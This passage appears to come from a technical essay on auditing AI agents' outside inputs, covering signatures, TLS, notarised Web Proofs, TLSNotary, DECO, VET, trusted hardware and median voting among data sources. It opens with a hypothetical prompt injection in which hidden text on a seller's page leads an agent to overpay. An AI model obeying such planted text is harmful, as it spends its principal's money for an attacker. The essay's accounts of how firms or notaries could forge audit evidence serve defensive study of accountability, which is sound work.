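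Like the 10-gigabyte minimum for shared storage, the contract turns part of the designers' intention into a rule that an auditor can check. It cannot cover everything, because an agent with no freedom to choose would be of little use. Suppose an agent may spend up to 50 dollars on spare parts. It reads hidden text on a seller's page telling it to prefer that seller, and it pays 40 dollars for a part available elsewhere for 15. The payment is within the contract, so an auditor who checks it against the rules finds no fault.

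Here too, different events can leave identical logs. Suppose the log shows a page offering a part for 40 dollars and the agent's payment, but the part never arrives. The page may have been fraudulent, or it may have been honest and the parcel was lost. Or the firm that runs the agent may have written the page into the log during the run to disguise a payment to a friend. The agent passes replay in all three cases.

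An invented page with hidden instructions would serve a dishonest firm even better, because the firm would look like the victim of an attack. An auditor who visits the address a week later and finds no such text learns little, since the owner of a real hostile page could have removed the text by then. To tell whether the page ever existed, the auditor needs evidence from someone other than the firm.

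## What can be shown about where an outside input came from?

Suppose a firm's agent paid 40 dollars for a part that sold elsewhere for 15, and the firm blames hidden text on the seller's page. An auditor can test that explanation at four levels, each harder to reach than the one before.

| Claim about the page | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had this text when the agent paid | The firm's log, if somebody else held its authenticator by then | The firm may have written the text itself |
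| The seller's site sent this text | The site's signature, or a statement from a witness who took part in the connection | The site may have sent false information |
| Other sources agree with the text | Signed or witnessed statements from those sources | The sources may have copied one another |
| The text is true | An inspection of the part, not cryptography | The inspector may be mistaken |

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, distinguish a statement's origin from its truth in their rules for what an AI agent may assert from its stored records. Proving who wrote a statement does not prove that it is true, and an unsupported statement may still be true. So the hostile page may have existed even if the firm has no proof of it.

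### Inputs that their senders sign

The simplest evidence of origin is a signature from the sender. Suppose the firm runs its agent for a garage, and the garage signs each order: "Order 17, to the firm, 3 March: buy one brake part for at most 50 dollars." The agent's rules require a signed order for every purchase. The firm can no longer invent an order to cover a payment to a friend, because it does not have the garage's key, and the garage cannot later deny having placed the order.

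A signed order needs a number, a recipient and a date. Without the number, the firm could use one signed order to justify two purchases. Without the recipient's name, another firm could present the order as its own. A signature does not stop the firm from ignoring an order, so the garage also needs an acknowledgement or a challenge through witnesses.

Agents can also sign what they send to one another. Suppose one agent reads a web page and summarises it for a second, which tells a third to make a payment. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* has the agents log a signed hash of the input and output at each step. If the page contained hostile text, an investigator who has both the log and the texts can trace it to the step where it entered. The signatures show which agent passed the text on, though that agent may itself have been hijacked. For billing, *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) carries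 the user's signed authorisation through an agent's calls until the provider settles the bill for each request.

Signing can reduce privacy. If a patient's signed question to a medical assistant leaks, the signature proves to anyone that the patient wrote it, for as long as the signature scheme remains secure, whereas the patient could deny having written an unsigned question. Storing only a hash in the log and leaving the text with the patient until there is a dispute can reduce this risk. Some signature schemes also let the holder of a signed document reveal only part of it, such as that they are over 18 but not their date of birth. In tests reported in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ordinary signatures for agents' certificates and records took 97 microseconds to verify, and a more private version with selective disclosure took 13.8 milliseconds.

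Keys are also hard for ordinary people to look after. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a signature proves possession of a key but does not identify the person using it. A thief with the garage owner's phone can sign orders, and an owner who regrets an order can claim that a thief signed it. In their design, the agent checks the operator's biometric data, such as a fingerprint, against a stored template before it obeys, and produces a proof of that check for others. Somebody still has to replace lost keys and keep a register of which key belonged to whom and when.

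### Why a web page comes without a signature

Most web pages travel over TLS, the encryption behind https. When the agent's machine connects to the seller's site, the site sends a certificate in which an authority confirms that a certain key belongs to the site's domain name. The site uses that key to sign a fresh key for this connection. The two machines then compute a shared secret and derive from it the session keys that protect everything they send. Each piece of data carries an authentication code computed with those keys, so if somebody on the network changes the price from 40 to 15, the code no longer matches and the agent's machine rejects the data.

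The agent's machine can rely on the code because only it and the site could have computed it, and the machine did not write the page itself. The auditor can't be sure of that, because the firm holds the same keys as the site. The firm could write a page with hidden instructions, compute matching codes and hand over a recording with no visible flaw. The site's signature covers the fresh key but not the page, so it can help show that the firm connected to the site, but not what the site sent. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by an open-source project that produces evidence about web sessions, compares such a recording to a screenshot.

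Sites could sign their pages separately, but they have little reason to. A signature would mostly help strangers hold the site to what it published, and a site that builds a different page for each visitor would have to sign every one. *AEX* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to language models sign a record tying each output to its request. The signature proves that the company gave this output for this request, but it doesn't rule out the influence of a hidden prompt or private document.

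### A witness inside the connection

A Web Proof, also called a notarised TLS session, works even with sites that don't sign their data. A witness, called the notary, takes part in the connection while it is open, so the firm's machine, called the prover, cannot compute the authentication codes alone. The notary cannot join afterwards, because by then the prover has had the full keys and could have forged the session's contents.

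The method depends on splitting the shared secret. In a small example, all results are remainders after division by 23, and everyone starts from 5. The site's secret number is 6, the prover's is 3 and the notary's is 4.

- The site sends out 5^6 = 8.
- The prover computes 5^3 = 10 and the notary 5^4 = 4. The prover multiplies the two, gets 17, and sends that to the site as if it came from a single visitor.
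- The site computes 17^6 = 12, which is the shared secret.
- The prover computes 8^3 = 6 and the notary 8^4 = 2. Since 6 × 2 = 12, they hold the secret between them, but neither knows it.

Real connections use very large numbers and elliptic curves, on which the two shares are combined by addition instead of multiplication. TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* describes the further steps that turn the result into two shares of the session secret without revealing the secret to either party.

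The session then continues as follows:

1. The prover and the notary encrypt the request together, using multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The prover sends the request to the site.
2. The site replies as it would to any visitor. The prover and the notary check the authentication codes together, and only the prover gets to read the page.
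3. The prover commits to the content of the session, in effect by handing over a fingerprint of it, before it could have forged a reply.
4. The notary signs a short statement. According to TLSNotary, it contains the prover's commitment to the text and another to the data that identify the site. The notary learns neither the text nor which site it was, though it does see the time, the length of the messages and the number of exchanges.
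5. The prover gives the auditor the signed statement and the parts of the text it chooses to reveal. It can black out a password.

The auditor checks that the signature belongs to a notary the auditor accepts, that the site's key has a valid certificate for the seller's domain, and that the revealed text matches the commitment. If all three hold and the notary was honest, the seller's site sent that text.

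### What notarising an agent costs

The operator of an AI agent may want to forge the model's replies as well as web pages. According to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The paper's system, VET, publishes an identity document for each agent that lists its model and tools, the code that builds requests and reads replies, and the notary's key. To verify an output, an auditor checks the Web Proof, then that the request and reply fit the listed code, and finally that the reply contains the output.

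Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models, using a 500-byte request and a reply of about a kilobyte. They compared direct calls, notarised calls, and calls through a proxy in trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it runs. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
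| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues summarise the overhead as typically under three times a direct call. That is right for short conversations, but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still below three times, and Mistral 3B is at almost eight. The overhead grows because each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so the notary has more data to process each time. The multiples for long conversations may be somewhat too high, since they measured the direct call for a single message only, and a direct call with a long history would also take longer. They suggest having the agent summarise older messages from time to time.

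The simplest version kept a single notarised connection open for the whole conversation. It took 9.8 seconds to set up and ran out of capacity after six messages. The final version opens a new connection for each message and prepares the next one while the current one is running, which cuts the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds.

The work needed to notarise a text depends on its length, not on the size of the model. The alternative is to prove mathematically that the model computed its answer correctly, which is far slower. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per token for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model.

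The extra traffic may matter more than the delay. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that after an upgrade planned for 2025, a prover that sends a one-kilobyte request and receives a 100-kilobyte page would have to upload about 39 megabytes to the notary. That is manageable for a trading agent that makes a few decisions a day, but it would be difficult for an agent that reads hundreds of pages an hour.

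VET's guarantees assume that outside services behave as specified, so a Web Proof of a model's reply does not show that the company ran the model it advertises. The guarantees also cover only outputs that are eventually delivered, because the operator can always delay or withhold a result.

### Proxies that fetch the page

A proxy avoids splitting keys because it fetches the page for the agent or relays the connection. If the proxy runs in trusted hardware, the hardware certifies the proxy's program, which signs what it receives. In the tests, this added between zero and 20 percent overhead to a direct call. But the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so passwords and private prompts are safe only as long as the hardware is secure. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend it for public data. They built a trading agent that fetches market prices through a hardware proxy and notarises its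 calls to the model. A decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy.

Trusted hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, estimates that one such attack, TEE.fail, takes 1,000 dollars and 15 minutes with the machine. The evidence therefore depends on the data centre's locks and staff to keep attackers out, but a firm under audit that owns the machine already has physical access to it.

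A proxy can also work without special hardware. In the version TLSNotary added in 2026, the prover holds the full keys, but the encrypted traffic passes through the witness, who keeps a copy. The prover then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true, to show that its text matches that traffic. The prover cannot substitute another page, since the witness has the site's original bytes. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), this method is much faster, but it fails if an attacker can redirect the witness's connection to a fake site. The real site also sees the witness's address instead of the prover's, and may block it.

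Users accept weaker guarantees for speed. Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, used notarised sessions to verify payments and then moved to trusted hardware. TLSNotary, which argues against the move and admits it is not neutral, reports in *Where does your trust live?* (2026) that verification time fell from about thirty seconds to under one.

### TLSNotary and DECO

Dan Smidt proposed TLSNotary on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. He wanted people who bought bitcoin from strangers by bank transfer to be able to prove a payment from the bank's own website. A working version came out in 2014, but it depended on details of early TLS and stopped working as sites moved to TLS 1.2, according to the project's history, *10+ Years of TLSNotary* (TLSNotary, 2025).

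*DECO* (2019) introduced a way to prove to a third party that data came from a particular website over TLS 1.2 or 1.3, without trusted hardware or changes to the site. Over a wide-area network, its three-party handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query took 2.52 seconds. TLSNotary's developers began using similar methods in 2022, with a grant from a team at the Ethereum Foundation.

Neither TLSNotary nor DECO is yet a finished product that an auditor could require. TLSNotary announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026 and is working toward general availability. It supports TLS 1.2, and as of May 2026 the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary* listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused. The oracle company Chainlink has offered DECO to outside developers in a public test environment since October 2024. *πCreds* (2026) notes that other companies do run related systems in production.

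Quantum computing could also undermine evidence that must last for decades. IPTF, an Ethereum group that documents privacy methods, warns that a large quantum computer would break both the connection and the protocol between prover and notary. It advises planning to notarise long-lived data again, because nobody has yet worked out how to run a quantum-safe key exchange inside the split computation.

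### When the notary is dishonest

If a firm and a notary collude, they hold both shares of the key and so have the same key as the site. They can then invent a session with any site that will pass every check. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* concludes that whoever relies on the signed statement must "absolutely trust the Notary". An auditor who is online during the session can act as the witness and does not need to trust anyone, but most audits happen later.

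The auditor can demand statements from several notaries. If three out of five must agree, the firm has to corrupt three to fake an input. Each notary attends its own session, so the firm has to fetch the page several times, and the auditor can compare only the parts that should not change between fetches, such as the price.

Some projects require notaries to put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave, but the misbehaviour is hard to prove. PeerReview can expose a node that signs two different hashes for one log entry, because the two signatures contradict each other. A notary that signs an invented session leaves no such contradiction. Even if an honest notary records different text from the same address a minute later, this doesn't prove that the first session was invented, because sites change and treat visitors differently. Unlike exposure in PeerReview, a Web Proof is therefore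 only as reliable as a named third party, the notary.

### Pages that vary and pages that change

Suppose the seller's site shows the agent a price of 40 dollars and shows other visitors 15. A notarised session proves that the agent saw 40 dollars. An auditor who opens the page from his own office sees 15 dollars, and without the proof he would suspect the firm of lying. DECO includes an application in which a buyer proves the price a shop showed him in order to complain of price discrimination.

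When the prover connects directly to a site, the connection looks like one from an ordinary visitor, although the timing of the traffic might reveal the notary. A proxy connects from its own address, so a hostile site can send it a clean page and include hidden instructions only for visitors that look like AI agents. If the proxy certifies its own copy of the page while the agent reads a separate one, the record will contain a page the agent never saw.

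A Web Proof remains valid if the page later changes, because the notary's signature does not depend on what the site shows now. This is its main advantage over a link. *VCT* (2026), in discussing records of chatbot conversations, notes that the company can often still alter the content behind a shared link, and that users can edit exported text and forge screenshots.

But an old proof stays valid, so the firm can present it as new. If the part cost 15 dollars last year, the firm could use a notarised page from then to claim falsely that it still does. Grigor and colleagues say that VET does not prevent this, and suggest adding timestamps or a public random number that nobody could have known earlier. If the request includes such a number, the session cannbe older than the number.

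### Ten pages fetched, one logged

A firm that wants to overpay a friend can have its agent fetch pages from ten sellers, notarise every session, and keep only the friend's page and two more expensive ones. All three proofs are genuine, but the friend looks cheap. The firm can also ask the model ten times which seller to choose and publish only the answer it likes. Grigor and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

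The notary could number each client's sessions, as HANSARD's recorders number log entries, so that the auditor could tell from any gaps that the firm had withheld some. But if the firm can use a second notary or read pages without one, it can read a page before deciding whether to notarise it.

A better defence is to take the choice away from the firm. The garage's contract could name five sellers and require a notarised page from each at noon on the day of the purchase, so that any missing page would be noticeable. A missing page would justify only suspicion, because the firm may say the seller's site was down, so the contract has to state in advance what happens when a page is missing.

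### Five weather stations and a median

A station can prove that a wind reading came from it and still send a false one. The harbour can ask other stations too. Suppose the wind is about 3 metres per second and five stations each send a signed reading. The harbour closes if the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 18 metres per second or more.

| Honest readings | False readings | In order | Median |
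|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 4 | 20 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 20 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 20, 20 | 3, 3, 4, 20, 20 | 4 |
| 3, 4 | 20, 20, 20 | 3, 4, 20, 20, 20 | 20 |

The median of five readings tolerates two liars but not three. Three of the readings are at or below the median and three are at or above it, counting the median itself both times. If at most two readings are false, each group contains an honest one, so the median falls between the lowest and highest honest values. In general, the median of readings from 2f + 1 sources tolerates f liars. An average is much easier to distort. Two liars who each report 60 would raise it to (3 + 3 + 4 + 60 + 60) / 5 = 26 and close the harbour.

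Two false readings can still decide a close case. If the honest stations measure 14, 16 and 19, two false readings of 20 make the median 19 and the harbour closes, whereas two false readings of 0 make the median 14 and the harbour stays open. The median is sure to be close to the true wind speed only if the honest stations measure nearly the same wind.

These figures also assume that all five reports arrive. If the harbour acts on the first three, the network may have delayed two accurate reports, leaving one true reading of 3 and two false readings of 20, which give a median of 20. To tolerate f false reports while f reports are missing, the harbour needs 3f + 1 stations. With five stations, it can wait for four reports and tolerate one false report, but not two.

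The median protects the harbour's decision without proving who lied, since neighbouring stations can honestly measure different winds.

### When the sources copy one another

Suppose stations B, C and D have stopped maintaining their sensors and repeat whatever station A reports. If A's operator lies and reports 20, the harbour receives 20 from all four stations and 3 from station E. The median is 20, so one false report has determined the result, although every signature is genuine and the operators of B, C and D may believe the readings they send.

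He and Yu call this "false corroboration" and give a test for it. Each record links to the records it was made from, and so on back to its original sources. Two records count as independent only if each has at least one accepted original source and they share none. By this test the harbour has two independent readings, A's 20 and E's 3, so there is no majority.

The test depends on an honest account of where each record came from. If B logs A's figure as a reading from its own sensor, B looks independent. He and Yu's rules make this harder by accepting a direct observation only after checking the device's identity, the time and the path by which the data arrived. An auditor can also look for shared mistakes and identical readings, since two working sensors seldom agree to the last decimal place for a whole day. Sources can also be wrong together without any copying, for example if all five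 stations bought the same faulty sensor.

Ten news sites may reprint one agency's report, and an agent that notarised all ten pages would have ten valid proofs but only one source. Chainlink is a network that supplies outside data to blockchains. Galaxy, a financial firm, describes its 2017 design as gathering data from several providers and combining the results across independent nodes. Using many nodes protects against a dishonest node, but if they all read the same provider, they will all repeat its errors.

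### A true record of a false statement

The seller's page lists the part as genuine and in stock. A Web Proof shows that the listing came from the seller's site, so if the part turns out to be counterfeit, the garage can hold the seller responsible for it. Without the proof, the seller could claim that the firm had made the page up. Proof of origin is therefore useful even when the statement is false, because it moves the investigation from the firm to the seller. But the agent cannot learn from the proof, when it pays, that the part is counterfeit.

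The same holds for hidden instructions. A notarised copy of the hostile page supports the firm's account that its agent was attacked, but the firm may have asked the seller to put the text there, and the copy would be the same either way.

Signing data closer to where it arises reduces the ways to falsify it but does not eliminate them. If a wind sensor signed its readings with its own key, the station could not invent them, but someone could still produce a false reading by pointing a fan at the sensor.
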